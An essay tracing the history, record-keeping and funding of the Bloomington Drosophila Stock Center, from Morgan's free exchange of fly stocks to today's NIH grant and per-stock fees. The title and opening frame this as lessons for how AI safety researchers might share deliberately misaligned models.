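# The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center and what it suggests for sharing misaligned AI models

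## Fly stocks and how laboratories shared them before 1987

The Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, at Indiana University, keeps more than 90,000 living strains of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and mails copies to laboratories around the world. Some AI safety researchers deliberately train models to show a known bad behavior so they can study it, and other groups need copies of those models to check or extend the work. Fly geneticists had been mailing one another flies for some seventy-five years before the center opened, and what it does for them determines which of its functions would help AI safety researchers and which would not.

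### What a stock is

A stock, also called a strain or line, is a breeding population of flies with a known genetic make-up that a laboratory maintains over many generations. The historian Bangham (2019) writes in *Living collections* that a stock is usually kept in a vial two centimeters across and ten high, with a cotton wool plug at the top and a firm jelly of agar, yeast, cornmeal and sugar at the bottom. Adults lay eggs on the jelly, the larvae burrow into it, and the life cycle takes about ten days at 25 °C. To share a stock, a laboratory moves a few flies to a second vial, waits for them to breed, then posts one vial and keeps the other.

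Fruit flies are about two millimeters long, brown and gray. Some mutations are visible, such as white eyes or curled wings, but in the great majority of stocks one mutant fly looks much like another. A geneticist who wants to use a stock has to know its genotype (which versions of which genes the flies carry), where it came from and which experiments have used it, and none of that is visible in the vial. Bangham considers a stock useless without a correct label and an accessible record. *Brief guide to Drosophila maintenance and husbandry* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the label give the genotype with chromosome numbers, a stock number, the date the culture began, and whether a backup vial exists.

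Freezing fly embryos and reviving them later was not reliable during the twentieth century, and Bangham wrote in 2019 that it still was not. Laboratories have therefore had to keep their stocks alive by moving the flies to fresh food before the old food dries out or the vial fills up. Jung and colleagues advise doing this every two to three weeks at 25 °C. At 18 °C, where an egg takes about 19 days to become an adult, the interval is six or seven weeks. Bangham, who once worked as a fly researcher, recalls that her laboratory had few backup copies elsewhere, so losing its collection would have ended some lines for good.

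### Balancers and the GAL4/UAS system

A stock can lose its mutation even when the flies are fed regularly and thriving, because harmful mutations tend to disappear from a population. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and many mutations do no visible harm in one copy but kill a fly that inherits two. Suppose that every fly in a vial has one mutated copy, *m*, and one normal copy, +. Each parent passes on either copy with equal chance, so a quarter of the eggs get *m*/*m* and die, half get *m*/+, and a quarter get +/+. One in three survivors therefore does not carry the mutation. If the flies keep mating at random, the share that carries it after *n* generations is 2/(*n* + 2), which is half after two generations and one in six after ten, and ten generations can pass in a hundred days. In a vial of twenty or thirty adults, chance may remove the remaining carriers sooner, and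 nobody would notice, because carriers look normal.

Fly geneticists solve this with a balancer chromosome. In a balancer, several long segments run in reverse order; geneticists call these reversals inversions. It also has a dominant marker, meaning a mutation that shows in a fly with only one copy, such as curled wings, and it is itself lethal in two copies. Now give every fly in the vial one *m* chromosome and one balancer:

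| Egg inherits | Share of eggs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *m* and *m* | 1/4 | dies |
| *m* and balancer | 1/2 | lives, curled wings |
| balancer and balancer | 1/4 | dies |

Half the eggs die in every generation, and every survivor has the same genotype as its parents. The keeper can check the stock by eye, because no fly in it should have straight wings.

Paired chromosomes normally exchange pieces when a female makes her eggs, a process called crossing-over. Without the inversions, an exchange could produce a chromosome that carried neither the mutation nor the balancer's lethal defect, and flies carrying it would take over the vial. The inversions make such exchanges rarer and keep most of the resulting chromosomes from reaching the next generation. *Identification and Characterization of Breakpoints and Mutations on Drosophila melanogaster Balancer Chromosomes* notes that a double exchange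 inside a long stretch with no inversion breakpoint can still swap sequence between the two chromosomes, though this is rare.

*The joy of balancers* (Miller, Cook and Hawley, 2019) dates the first description of balancers to nearly a hundred years before its own publication. According to Komel's *Technology in scientific practice* (2023), the geneticist Hermann Muller found an early example by accident in 1920. He was trying to assemble a single X chromosome with more than a dozen markers, including one for narrow, "bar" eyes, when he noticed a culture in which no sons had bar eyes. Sons have only one X, so a lethal mutation on it kills them. Muller concluded that his chromosome had acquired a lethal mutation and also suppressed crossing-over. He named the stock *ClB* and later used it to measure how often X-rays cause mutations, work that won him a Nobel Prize.

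Balancers also help geneticists build flies with several altered genes. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one parent has gene A on the second chromosome and another has gene B on the third. The researcher crosses each with a strain that has balancers for both chromosomes, mates selected offspring from the two crosses, and uses their markers to pick out the young that have A opposite one balancer and B opposite the other. Those flies breed true as a new stock.

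The GAL4/UAS system came much later, in 1993 according to *Exploring Aβ Proteotoxicity and Therapeutic Candidates Using Drosophila melanogaster*, but thousands of stocks in modern collections depend on it. It lets a researcher switch on a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. GAL4 is a yeast protein that activates genes, and UAS is the DNA sequence it binds. One stock, the driver line, makes GAL4 in a single kind of tissue. A second stock carries the gene of interest behind UAS, where it stays inactive without GAL4. When the researcher crosses the two, the gene is active in their offspring only where the driver makes GAL4. The experiments in *VP3.15, a dual GSK-3β/PDE7 inhibitor, reduces glioblastoma tumor growth*, for instance, used a driver that works only in glia, the supporting cells of the nervous system.

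Two hundred stocks, half of them driver lines and half UAS lines, allow ten thousand different crosses, so the value of each line rises with the number of others that a laboratory can obtain. *Drosophila melanogaster as a versatile model organism to study genetic epilepsies* reports that researchers can now choose among more than 10,000 characterized driver lines.

### Free exchange from Morgan's laboratory

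The habit of sharing flies began in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University, where the first striking mutants turned up in 1910. Morgan and his students Calvin Bridges, Alfred Sturtevant and Muller soon had more mutants than they could handle. They were mapping genes, working out their order along a chromosome from how often crossing-over separates them. Good maps needed very large numbers of flies, which produced new mutants that also had to be mapped. According to the historian Kohler (1999) in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, Morgan was so short of help in 1911 and 1912 that he sent mutant stocks and instructions to biology teachers in small colleges, who did part of the work at their own pace in return for a doctorate.

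From these early years on, qualified researchers who asked the group for a stock got it free, with no conditions on its use. The group shared both published mutants and new ones it was still studying. Kohler reconstructs the etiquette from letters sent with the flies. Recipients were expected to send stocks in return when asked. They also told the donor what experiments they planned, which made it awkward to overtake a colleague and then claim ignorance. Tools belonged to the whole community, although it was polite to ask the maker before using an especially elaborate stock. When the Swedish geneticist Gert Bonnier used one of Bridges's special stocks without asking, others wondered whether they could trust him with more. People paid only for classroom flies, because schools had nothing to trade.

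The penalty for bad behavior was exclusion from the exchange, and Kohler knows of no case in which anyone had to impose it. He explains this mainly by abundance. A group with more mutants than it could study lost little by giving them away, and it gained allies. Mapping was then a disputed method, and other laboratories were more likely to accept it once they had made it work themselves. Morgan gave the same explanation when he wrote to his patron that "Drosophila is like the air we breathe— there is enough for all."

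Morgan's remark is a participant's view of his own generosity, and Kohler adds that American biologists of the time already prized mutual aid, so abundance alone cannot explain the exchange. Bangham, drawing on Kohler's research, gives a less flattering account, in which a few powerful people promoted the exchange to share the labor of mapping and to keep track of who was working on what. The two readings are compatible, because the disclosure rule supported both sharing and monitoring. Kohler thinks the customs would have been quite different with a less prolific organism, which is a reason for care in applying them to other fields.

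Komel reports that Columbia had over a hundred fly strains in 1914 and more than three times as many ten years later. Requests for stocks could be informal. In 1926 a zoology professor in Oklahoma, Asa Orrin Weese, wrote to Muller asking for a bottle of "eyeless" flies because a student wanted to study the mutant's embryos. Muller carried his collection from job to job, and arrived in Leningrad in 1933 with 10,000 vials and 1,000 bottles.

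Bridges did much of this work. He kept the group's common stocks and spent a great deal of his time mailing them out with directions for their use. After Morgan moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1928, the collection there became more formal. From the 1930s it held nearly 600 stocks and had its own paid curator. The geneticist Thomas Kaufman, who would later bring the collection to Indiana, names Bridges and Sturtevant as its founders. After Morgan and Bridges died, Sturtevant took charge, then passed the responsibility to his student Edward Lewis, who always employed a manager for the flies.

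In 1934 Milislav Demerec, a geneticist at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, announced a second stock center there, with support from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, the Rockefeller Foundation and the American Society of Naturalists. Demerec (1934) explained in *Drosophila stock center at Cold Spring Harbor* that it would supply laboratories in Europe and the eastern United States, which were far from the Pasadena center, and keep duplicates of the valuable Pasadena stocks in case the originals were lost. The Carnegie Institution had also obtained permission from the US Department of Agriculture to import living flies and move them between states. That permission covered both centers and the laboratories that cooperated with them, so each laboratory did not have to negotiate its own.

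### The newsletter and the Red Book

Free exchange only works if people know who has what. In March 1934 Bridges and Demerec brought out the first issue of *Drosophila Information Service*, a newsletter they compiled from material that fly researchers sent in. The preface, which the Drosophila Information Service still quotes on its own page, credited much of the field's success to "the policy of a free exchange of material and information." The newsletter carried preliminary results and technical tips, but its most urgent purpose, according to Bangham, was to tell readers which laboratory had which stocks and how to get them. A laboratory could receive the newsletter only if it allowed the editors to print its own stock list, which turned Morgan's informal expectation of reciprocity into a rule that an editor could enforce.

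In the newsletter's second issue, Muller (1934) argued in *Stock lists* that no single order for the lists could suit everybody. One laboratory might want all stocks with a certain kind of inversion listed together, and another might prefer to group them by the position of a gene. The Drosophila Information Service (1966) printed 1,100 copies of an issue in which readers looking for a fly began with an index of cities. The index gave the volume and page where each laboratory's list had last appeared, and some of those lists were several volumes old.

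Nobody checked the published stock lists against the vials in the laboratories. In the Drosophila Information Service (1986), a laboratory announced that it did not have a stock named Barlike-eyes and never had. An earlier issue had included the stock in the laboratory's list by mistake, and several people had requested it before the correction appeared. The 1986 issue also included new stock lists, reports of new mutants and an updated directory of fly researchers, and it announced a price rise to seven dollars a copy.

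Stock lists gave the names of mutants, and researchers looked up what the names meant in a printed catalogue. Bridges and Katherine Brehme produced the first edition, *The Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster*, in 1944. It described the visible effects and genetics of every known laboratory mutant. Brehme revised it in the 1950s, Dan Lindsley and Ed Grell in the 1960s, and Lindsley and Georgiana Zimm in the late 1980s. Geneticists called the last two versions the Red Book. Revision had become slow because there were so many mutants to describe. Lindsley and Zimm published their new edition in installments through the newsletter. According to the 1986 issue, a later installment would cover the mutations beginning with L and the parts of the old Red Book that they had not yet reached.

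### The 1941 conference and the Caltech collection

Biologists kept collections of other organisms too, and in the late 1930s the foundations that paid for many of these collections began to wonder whether there were too many. Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, asked Vannevar Bush of the Carnegie Institution whether the two bodies could coordinate their grants, or perhaps set up one comprehensive center for the genetic stocks of flies, mice, rabbits, fungi and other organisms. He proposed a conference to find out what biologists thought, and the National Research Council convened it in Washington in 1941.

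The delegates rejected the single center. They thought that most organisms needed their own specialists, and that strains were safest with "the workers most actively engaged in their study", whether they worked for a government, a university or a museum. They also thought a variety of institutions was the safest arrangement overall. Bangham reports that they considered the maize and fruit fly communities the best organized because of their newsletters. Cornell University (1934) explained the value of the maize newsletter in a letter sent to maize geneticists with an inventory of stocks. Building up a particular stock could take several years, so a researcher needed to know whether somebody already had it. People who worked with dogs, rats, chickens or guinea pigs had no newsletter and depended on individual laboratories, bird fanciers, drug companies and breeders.

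The delegates' first argument, about expertise, applies to a center for all organisms but not to one for flies alone, whose staff would be fly geneticists. Their second argument, about safety, is harder to set aside, because a single fire could destroy all of a field's stocks if they were kept in one building. Demerec's duplicate stocks at Cold Spring Harbor had been meant to guard against the same risk. The conference did not settle who should pay. The National Research Council appointed a Committee on the Maintenance of Genetic Stocks to coordinate the providers. When Demerec retired in 1960, the committee took over editing *Drosophila Information Service*, which kept the newsletter going for another thirty years.

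The Caltech collection also continued, with a grant from the National Science Foundation from 1958. It grew from nearly 600 stocks in the 1930s to about 1,600 by the early 1980s. Kaufman describes them as mostly classic mutations, rearranged chromosomes and balancers that had accumulated. Caltech still sent them to fly researchers at no charge.

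## How Bloomington became the main collection, 1987 to 2001

### The move from Caltech

In the early 1980s Edward Lewis was retiring, and Caltech did not want to keep the fly collection after he left. Kaufman heard the news while chatting with Dan Lindsley, who co-wrote the Red Book, in the lunch line at the annual meeting of fly researchers at Asilomar, on the California coast. Kaufman ran a fly laboratory at Indiana University, which had excellent facilities for flies and low costs, and he offered to take the collection there. Lindsley agreed to talk to Lewis.

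Kaufman also had somebody in mind to run it. Kathleen Matthews had joined his laboratory as a postdoc in 1979, according to Indiana University's *Major gift to establish endowment for IU Drosophila Stock Center* (2026), after a doctorate in Texas on transposons, pieces of DNA that can move within a genome. In Bloomington she studied the genes for a protein called α-tubulin and built her own equipment for separating proteins because nobody sold it yet. Kaufman knew that she liked doing science but did not want a traditional academic post, with its teaching and committee work. He admits that his offer was "not entirely altruistic," since she was also very well organized and he wanted the flies to keep having a manager, as they had under Lewis.

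Matthews accepted. Bangham reports that Matthews first managed the flies alongside her own research, but the job became her career, and she led the collection until she died in 2018.

After the conversation at Asilomar, Kaufman and Matthews had to write a new proposal so that the National Science Foundation (NSF) would transfer its grant from Caltech, and then arrange for the stocks to come by mail. The NSF's record of the new grant, *Collection of Mutant Types of Drosophila melanogaster*, lists a total of $230,928 for May 1987 to October 1989. Indiana University counts 1987 as the first year of the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center (the Center). Grens, in *Kathy Matthews, Drosophila Geneticist, Dies*, writes that Matthews directed it from 1986, which could also be right if she started work before the grant began.

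### The size of the early collection

Published figures for the Center's first years differ by a factor of more than four. Kaufman puts the Caltech collection at about 1,600 stocks in the early 1980s, and Bangham's interview with him gives 1,500 as the number he moved. The university says that Matthews took charge of fewer than 2,000. These figures are close enough for a living collection, which gains and loses stocks every year. But Bangham also writes that the Center had around 7,000 stocks when its rapid growth began in the late 1980s.

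Matthews and Kaufman reported yearly counts to the National Drosophila Board (1998), a committee that represents North American fly researchers:

| Year | Stocks in the collection | Stocks shipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 5,374 | 16,768 |
| 1994 | 5,140 | 23,274 |
| 1995 | 4,451 | 25,551 |
| 1996 | 4,482 | 32,502 |
| 1997 | 6,234 | 38,147 |

In August 1990 the Center took in a large set of stocks with P elements, transposons that geneticists use to disrupt or tag genes. The National Science Foundation's record of its 1994 award puts the whole collection at over 5,300 stocks, about 34% of which, or roughly 1,800, had marked transposon insertions. The P elements account for about half of the growth from 1,600 to 5,374 stocks, and other donations account for the rest. If the Center had held seven thousand stocks in the late 1980s, Matthews would have had to throw out several thousand of them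 by 1993 while adding 1,800, and neither she nor Kaufman mentions this. Bangham's figure of seven thousand is probably right for the end of the 1990s, a decade later, since the Center had 6,234 stocks in March 1998 and its advisers expected slow growth to between 8,000 and 10,000.

Between 1993 and 1995, the collection shrank by more than 900 stocks while yearly shipments rose by half, so a larger selection of flies does not explain the increase.

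### From stock lists to FlyBase

Bloomington attracted researchers partly because they could find out what stocks it had. Matthews put the stock list into a computer database and mailed copies on floppy discs. Don Gilbert, a fly biologist at Indiana who had moved into computing, then set up an archive of biology software and data on the early internet, and Matthews posted her lists there. She explained how to download them in the Drosophila Information Newsletter (1991), an electronic quarterly she edited with Carl Thummel of the University of Utah. Three files covered every stock at the Center in order of stock number. Others listed part of the collection in an order suited to a particular use, such as deficiencies (chromosomes with a segment missing) sorted by the location of the missing segment. These lists resolved most of Muller's old complaint about the fixed order of printed lists.

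Lindsley, meanwhile, had asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a year's support to finish what would be the last edition of the Red Book and to computerize its information. At the annual fly conference in New Orleans in April 1989, he told Matthews that he would not do another edition, and wondered whether the system that carried her stock lists could carry Red Book material too. Matthews organized an informal discussion at the conference, and about fifty people came, including DeLill Nasser of the NSF. They agreed to hold a workshop. Michael Ashburner, a geneticist at Cambridge, and Daniel Hartl of Washington University applied to the National Center for Human Genome Research for funding, and about twenty people attended the workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in December 1990.

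Hartl reported on the workshop in the newsletter. For decades the field had depended on a few volunteers to compile its reference works, and the data were now arriving too fast for one person to keep up without giving up a research career. Some volunteers could not continue anyway. Their databases also used different formats, so a reader could not go from the description of a mutation to a list of stocks that carried it. Kaufman, Matthews, Ashburner, William Gelbart and John Merriam agreed to start joining the databases together, with help from the National Library of Medicine. Gilbert's archive at Indiana already held Matthews's stock lists, Ashburner's tables of genes with their map positions and alternative names, and Merriam's list of cloned genes.

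FlyBase is the public database of fly genes, mutations and stocks. According to Bangham, the 1991 proposal for it to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, cited Matthews's database as one of the resources to build on. Groups at Harvard, Cambridge, Indiana and UCLA ran the project, and Kaufman was one of its founding principal investigators. The Indiana group shared a floor with the Center's staff, and they soon converted the Bloomington lists into a form that the FlyBase software could read. FlyBase was distributed first on magnetic tape and later on the web.

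Stock centers needed to use standard gene names so that researchers could find their flies. Two laboratories may independently find mutations in the same gene and give it different names. In the 1991 newsletter, Lindsley and Georgiana Zimm set out the rule that each gene should have one name and one symbol, with the earlier name generally taking priority. FlyBase used standard symbols of this kind to connect genes with mutations, publications and stocks. If a stock center still listed a fly under the rejected name, a researcher who looked up the gene in FlyBase would find the papers about it and the flies at centers that used the standard symbol, but not that fly, so nobody would order it even if the stock was healthy. A center could avoid this only by checking and correcting its entire list. Bloomington was well placed to do so, because two of FlyBase's founders were on its staff and the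 people who maintained the database worked down the hall.

### Mid-America

The other large American collection was in Ohio. Irwin Oster had started it around 1960 at the Institute for Cancer Research in Philadelphia, largely with duplicates of stocks that Muller kept at Indiana University, and moved it to Bowling Green State University later in the decade. It became the Mid-America Drosophila Stock Center. According to the grants database Grantome, it held 4,061 strains and mailed nearly 59,000 stocks from 1985 to 1989, to all fifty states and more than fifty foreign countries. That is almost 12,000 a year, compared with about 17,000 from Bloomington in 1993. The center sent flies to high schools and colleges for free.

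Mid-America was due for an NSF review in the mid-1990s, and many researchers worried that its collection had fallen behind. Before the review, the Genetics Society of America convened a panel of geneticists to assess the country's fly centers and recommend improvements. In a report dated November 1995, which Bangham found in the Center's papers, the panel judged the Bloomington collection to be "in excellent shape." The panel also said that the Mid-America flies were in excellent condition and praised the exceptional care they received from Phyllis Oster, who had taken over the daily work because her husband, Irwin, was in poor health.

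The panel criticized Mid-America's collection, database, location and staffing, but not its ability to keep flies alive. It thought that too many stocks were "archival," meaning old and no longer useful for research, and remarked that the list still looked strikingly like Muller's original holdings. Names in the database were inconsistent and far from the FlyBase standard, and correcting them would take a lot of work. Bowling Green also had too few advanced fly laboratories. Ron Woodruff, a respected geneticist there, helped run the center, but it had no experienced full-time fly researcher in charge. The panel wanted the center to hire a curator with a doctorate in fly genetics to modernize the collection.

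In September 1996 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Mid-America a final award of $288,000, with the expectation, according to its award record, that the most useful strains would move to Indiana. An NSF review panel had judged the center's operation and management unsatisfactory and recommended replacing the center, according to the National Drosophila Board. Nobody volunteered to start a new one, so the Board's advisory committee on stock centers favored putting everything in Bloomington, and Matthews agreed to take the useful stocks. Mid-America lost its federal funding in 1997 and closed, but in March 1998 Matthews was still waiting for a last shipment of 56 stocks.

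Matthews took only 1,016 of Mid-America's 4,198 stocks. Bloomington already held 914, and she declined the other 2,268, which included uncharacterized mutations, extra mutations in genes that the Center already covered, and chromosome rearrangements that people seldom ordered. She published lists of the declined stocks through FlyBase, announced the lists in an online newsgroup and emailed the Center's account holders, inviting people to take the flies themselves or argue for keeping them. Four people asked her to add stocks. That response supports the panel's opinion that much of the collection was out of date, at least for researchers at the time, but we can't tell from it what geneticists would have wanted from the same flies twenty years later. Matthews sent teachers to commercial suppliers, which charged about $5 a stock and sold all but one of the strains that Mid-America's users ordered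 most.

The NSF paid for the transfer and for expanding the Center. Matthews asked for a senior colleague to share the work and hired Kevin Cook, a biologist who was then a postdoc at Caltech. The Center added 1,798 stocks in 1997 and early 1998, a little over half of them from Mid-America. Another 660 came from the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project, which was sequencing the fly's DNA and disrupting its genes one by one, and 33 other donors sent 171.

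### Umeå

Europe's main center, at Umeå in northern Sweden, closed even though it had done much of what the American panel wanted from Mid-America. The Swedish Natural Science Research Council began funding it in 1979. Two years later the research councils of other European countries adopted it, which let it collect subscriptions from them. Its directors telephoned Ashburner for advice on which stocks to discard and what to aim for. When FlyBase arrived, the principal stock keeper, Karin Ekström, checked the whole list for names that broke the new rules, with help from a FlyBase software engineer in Cambridge. She then had to decipher and correct handwritten labels on the vials.

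Orders rose after this work. From the mid-1990s the European Union funded a joint project between Umeå and a newer, more specialized center at Szeged in Hungary. CORDIS's *Drosophila European Stock Centres*, a page in the EU's database of research results, reports that the two centers held over 10,000 stocks by the end of the project. Umeå shipped 3,684 stocks in 1997, and in 1999 the two together shipped more than 22,000. The project attributed the increase partly to researchers being able to see the stocks in FlyBase and order them with a form on the same site, and over 95% of requests came through that form, according to CORDIS. The comparison somewhat overstates FlyBase's effect, because it sets one center in 1997 against two in 1999, and Szeged was making large sets of new mutants available in the same years. Even so, FlyBase very likely contributed to the increase, because a researcher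 who found a gene there could order a mutant in it a minute later.

But subscriptions were voluntary, and while several research councils paid, others did not. One director remembered being surprised that Germany did not pay, because German fly genetics was thriving and its laboratories supported the center. The EU's research program for 1994 to 1998, which explicitly covered scientific infrastructure, filled part of the gap. The European Commission then ruled that the next program, from 1998 to 2002, would not pay operating costs. Umeå tried charging laboratories for each stock, but customers paid in many currencies, bank charges reduced the payments, and the senior stock keeper could not keep up with processing them.

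The Swedish center closed in 2000 and sent most of its stocks to a new center in Kyoto. Bangham dates the founding of the Kyoto center to 2001, while the Kyoto Stock Center gives 1999. The earlier date fits better with the arrival of the Swedish flies. Kyoto charges users for handling and postage, but a Japanese government agency and the center's host, the Kyoto Institute of Technology, support the upkeep of the stocks. The center therefore does not depend on voluntary contributions from foreign governments.

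### Care, records and money

Good care of the flies does not explain which centers survived. Mid-America's flies were in excellent condition, but the center closed. In the same decade, researchers complained about the flies they received from the National Drosophila Species Stock Center, which kept several hundred other species of *Drosophila*. That collection survived by moving to Tucson, Arizona, under new management. Sponsors who want to keep a collection can find it a better keeper, but nobody at the NSF seems to have thought that excellent care was a reason to keep Mid-America open.

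Records explain more, at least in the United States. Bangham considers them decisive for the contest between Bloomington and Mid-America, and the panel's report suggests that the mismatch with FlyBase put the whole Ohio collection at risk. But the panel also objected to the old stocks and the lack of fly laboratories nearby. All of these problems could have arisen because Mid-America had no full-time fly geneticist deciding what to add, discard and rename. Because one American center had all the weaknesses and the other had none, there is no way to tell how much the names alone mattered. Bloomington also had an advantage. Its names matched the standard early because Kaufman and Matthews had helped found the database that set it, while other centers had to convert theirs.

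Umeå is the better test of whether good records could secure a collection's funding, and there they were not enough. Its list conformed to FlyBase and demand was rising steeply. But researchers in EU member states got strains for free, so each additional order from them added work but no income, and a better catalogue may have made the shortfall worse. One reason people gave for the loss of EU funding was that fly genetics was weak in the host department, the same complaint that the American panel made about Bowling Green. The change in EU rules still looks like the more important cause, because it ended funding for the running costs of biological facilities generally, not just Umeå's.

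Money is the closest thing to a common cause of the two closures, though it worked differently in each. Umeå served laboratories in many countries, so each country's research council could leave the others to fund it and lose nothing until it closed. Its sponsors never rejected its flies or its catalogue. Mid-America had one main sponsor, the NSF, which withdrew because it thought the center badly run and had a better one to send the flies to. Secure money kept a center open, but in the United States a center had to earn that money by keeping its collection current and its catalogue usable. NSF officials had also begun to ask why they should pay the full cost of flies that served NIH-funded research, and by the mid-1990s Nasser had persuaded the NIH to share the cost of Bloomington, on terms that included charging users.

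Nobody had planned for one American center to hold nearly everything. The 1941 conference had favored a variety of institutions, and the NSF had paid for separate collections for decades. Bloomington got the Mid-America flies because it was in good order when the NSF lost patience with the Ohio center, and because no other laboratory wanted the job. Kyoto became the only other major center, and fly geneticists now depended on Bloomington for any stock that Kyoto did not also hold.

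## Federal grants and user fees, 1958 to 2026

For nearly forty years after the NSF's first grant to Caltech in 1958, fly geneticists could order stocks from the main American collections for free because the NSF covered the cost. The NSF began supporting Oster's center soon after that grant. By the 1980s it was funding three American fly centers and had committed to renewable grants for such shared facilities.

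### The joint award of 1994

NSF officials began to object to this arrangement during the 1980s. Free vials saved NIH-funded laboratories grant money, so the NSF was in effect subsidizing a richer agency. Nasser, the NSF's program director for eukaryotic genetics, calculated how much each agency was spending on shared resources for fly research, and the NIH eventually agreed to pay part of Bloomington's costs.

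The National Science Foundation (1994) awarded Indiana $1,775,316 for the five years from September 1994. The National Center for Research Resources, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences and the National Eye Institute, all parts of the NIH, shared the cost. The award was worth about $355,000 a year, nearly four times as much as the grant that had brought the collection from California.

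Under a later agreement, three NIH bodies transferred their share of the funding to the National Science Foundation, which added it to its own award, so the NIH did not run a separate grant. In return, the Center had to credit the NIH bodies in its publications and news releases, and give the National Center for Research Resources a list of its users each calendar year. The NIH could use that list to check how many of its own grantees were using the flies, which was the point Nasser had raised.

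Joint funding required the Center to start a cost recovery program, charging laboratories a small fee for each stock. Some fly researchers had strongly resisted earlier proposals to charge, understandably, because they had paid only for classroom flies since Morgan's time. But a grant fixed in advance could not keep up with orders. The Center shipped 23,274 stocks in 1994 and 38,147 in 1997, so an award of $355,000 a year fell from about $15 per stock shipped to about $9. This calculation leaves out the extra money the NSF paid for the move of the Mid-America flies.

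At first the fee was voluntary, and too few users paid it. Any one laboratory's payment made little difference to the Center, and a laboratory that paid nothing received the same flies. Umeå's voluntary subscriptions from research councils had the same weakness. From the late 1990s the Center made the fee compulsory, which it could enforce by declining to send flies.

Orders grew despite compulsory fees. In a later year, when the collection held 24,800 stocks, the Center received requests for about 165,300 samples, more than four times the number it shipped in 1997. Nobody knows how many more it would have sent for free. Over the same period, the share of stocks going to laboratories outside the United States rose from 24% to 44%. An American grant that covered all costs would have paid to send nearly half of the stocks abroad. Fees made foreign laboratories cover part of the cost without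 requiring an agreement from any research council.

### The NIH grant since 2014

The NSF and NIH continued to fund the Center jointly for about twenty years. During the last joint award that Grantome lists, a five-year renewal, the collection more than doubled to 52,684 stocks, and the Center sent 1.02 million samples (about 204,000 a year) to over 2,700 research groups in 55 countries.

The NSF no longer funds the Center. Kaufman's *A Remembrance*, written after Matthews died in 2018, describes three stages of funding: NSF money, then a cooperative agreement between the NSF and the NIH with user fees, then a subsidy from the NIH alone. The present NIH grant began on 15 August 2014, so NSF support probably ended that year. The Center's *Funding Sources* lists the NIH's Office of Research Infrastructure Programs as the main grant-giver, together with the NIH institutes for general medical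 sciences and for neurological disorders. Fees cover about 80% of the cost of the Center's services, and Indiana University gives additional support.

The NIH renewed the grant in 2024, and it now runs to 31 July 2029. It has three components:

| Component | Award for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Acquiring, keeping and distributing stocks | $762,138 |
| Curation and informatics | $279,973 |
| Applied research | $84,666 |
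| Total | $1,126,777 |

The first amount comes from NIH's *Resource Component*, the second from NIH's *Curation and Informatics Component* (2024) and the third from NIH's *Applied Research Component* (2024). The research money pays for work on a subset of driver lines that geneticists made for studying neurons. Staff will find out where else in the body these lines switch genes on, so that users can tell effects in the brain from effects in other tissues.

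In its renewal application, the center treats fees as its main source of operating money and asks the NIH to focus on funding the core management team, as the most effective use of federal funds. Fees therefore pay for most of the feeding, packing and mailing, and the grant mostly pays for the scientists who decide what the collection contains and help people use it.

If $1.13 million is about 20% of the Center's costs, it costs roughly $5.6 million a year to run, and users pay about $4.5 million of that. These estimates are rough because the 20% is rounded and may not be for exactly the same year as the $1.13 million.

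The NIH can also provide extra money in an emergency. NIH's *Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center at Indiana University* (2021) records a supplement of $352,166 to repair the COVID-19 pandemic's damage to the Center's operations. Stocks need fresh food every two weeks even when laboratories are closed and not ordering them, so a center funded only by fees would be very vulnerable to a long closure.

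### What a stock costs

The Center sets its prices by calendar year and lowers the price per stock as an account's total orders for the year increase. The prices below are for 2025 and two earlier years. Those for 2026 are probably a little higher, since prices rose about 3% from 2024 to 2025.

| | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 5th stock in the year | $17.00 | $28.00 | $28.80 |
| 6th to 100th | $7.00 | $17.30 | $17.80 |
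| 101st and after | $3.50 | $9.00 | $9.20 |
| Total for 150 stocks | $925.00 | $2,233.50 | $2,295.00 |
| Average per stock | $6.17 | $14.89 | $15.30 |
| NIH share of the Center's costs | about 25% | about 20% | about 20% |

The first column comes from the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center's *Stock, Handling & Postage Fees for 2017* (2017), and the others come from its later price lists (Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, 2024, 2025). The 2025 total is the sum of five stocks at $28.80 ($144), ninety-five at $17.80 ($1,691) and fifty at $9.20 ($460). A 151st stock would cost $9.20, less than a third of the price of the first.

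Handling and postage are extra. In 2025 the Center charged $6.30 to handle a shipment within the United States and $15.75 for one going abroad, and postage started at $5.10 and $14.85, respectively. A single stock sent to a foreign laboratory therefore cost at least $59.40 before any import duties or inspection fees, and more than half of that was handling and postage. The Center also limits foreign orders to $2,475 in stock fees and removes stocks from larger orders until they fall below that amount. Under this limit, a foreign laboratory's first order of the year could include up to 169 stocks.

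Prices have risen much faster than inflation. The same 150 stocks cost two and a half times as much in 2025 as in 2017, while American consumer prices rose by a little under a third. The smaller NIH share explains hardly any of this, because a fall in the grant from 25% to 20% of costs raises the users' share from 75% to 80%, an increase of only about 7%. The growth of the collection probably explains more, because it is now over 50% larger than in 2016 and staff have to feed every vial. Prices rose most for large orders. The price of the first five stocks went up by about 70%, while the two discounted prices went up by more than 150%.

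These prices can be used to check the estimate of the Center's income. Bilder and Irvine (2017) report in *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem* that the Center sent 217,000 samples in 2016 and had users in 3,300 laboratories, or about 66 samples per laboratory. At 2025 prices, 66 stocks cost $1,229.80, or $18.63 each. If the Center still sends about as many samples, stock fees bring in something like $4 million a year, reasonably close to the $4.5 million that the size of the grant implies.

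### The break-even point

The Center's managers decide which stocks to take and which to drop mainly by cost-effectiveness. Around 2017 they estimated that a stock broke even at about six orders a year. The surplus from stocks with more orders pays for stocks with fewer. The managers do not expect every stock to pay for itself, but they think the system would collapse if too many fell far short of breaking even.

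The average stock gets fewer than six orders. In 2016 the Center held 59,000 stocks, so its 217,000 samples came to 3.7 per stock. At that average, at most 61% of the stocks could have had six or more orders, and the real share must have been much lower, because some stocks are very popular and pull the average up.

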